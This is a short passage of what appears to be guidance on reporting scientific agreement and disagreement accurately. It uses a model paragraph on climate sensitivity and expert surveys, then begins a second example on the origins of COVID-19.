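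Five authors chosen by the Energy Secretary accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet but say this warming will do less economic damage than people commonly believe. Nearly all climate specialists say humans are the main cause of recent warming, including 151 of 153 in a survey published in 2021. The public is more divided. In a 2026 survey, 59% of Americans said warming is mostly human-caused and 27% said it is mostly natural. Scientists are less certain about how much warming to expect than about its cause. The UN's climate panel says doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause 2.5 to 4 °C of warming, while the five authors prefer estimates of 1.8 to 2.7 °C. What governments should do also depends on how people weigh costs today against harm in the future.

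The reporter gives the five authors' view without implying that they represent half the field, and says which group each percentage describes. In the last sentence, the reporter leaves the policy question open. If nobody had surveyed the specialists, the reporter should say so rather than guess that they "agree" or are "divided".

The same approach will make a question look open when it is. For the origin of COVID-19, the report might read:

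> Scientists disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. In a 2024 survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other researchers, about one in five thought a research accident was more likely, while most of the others favoured natural spread from an animal. Most gave an accident at least some chance.
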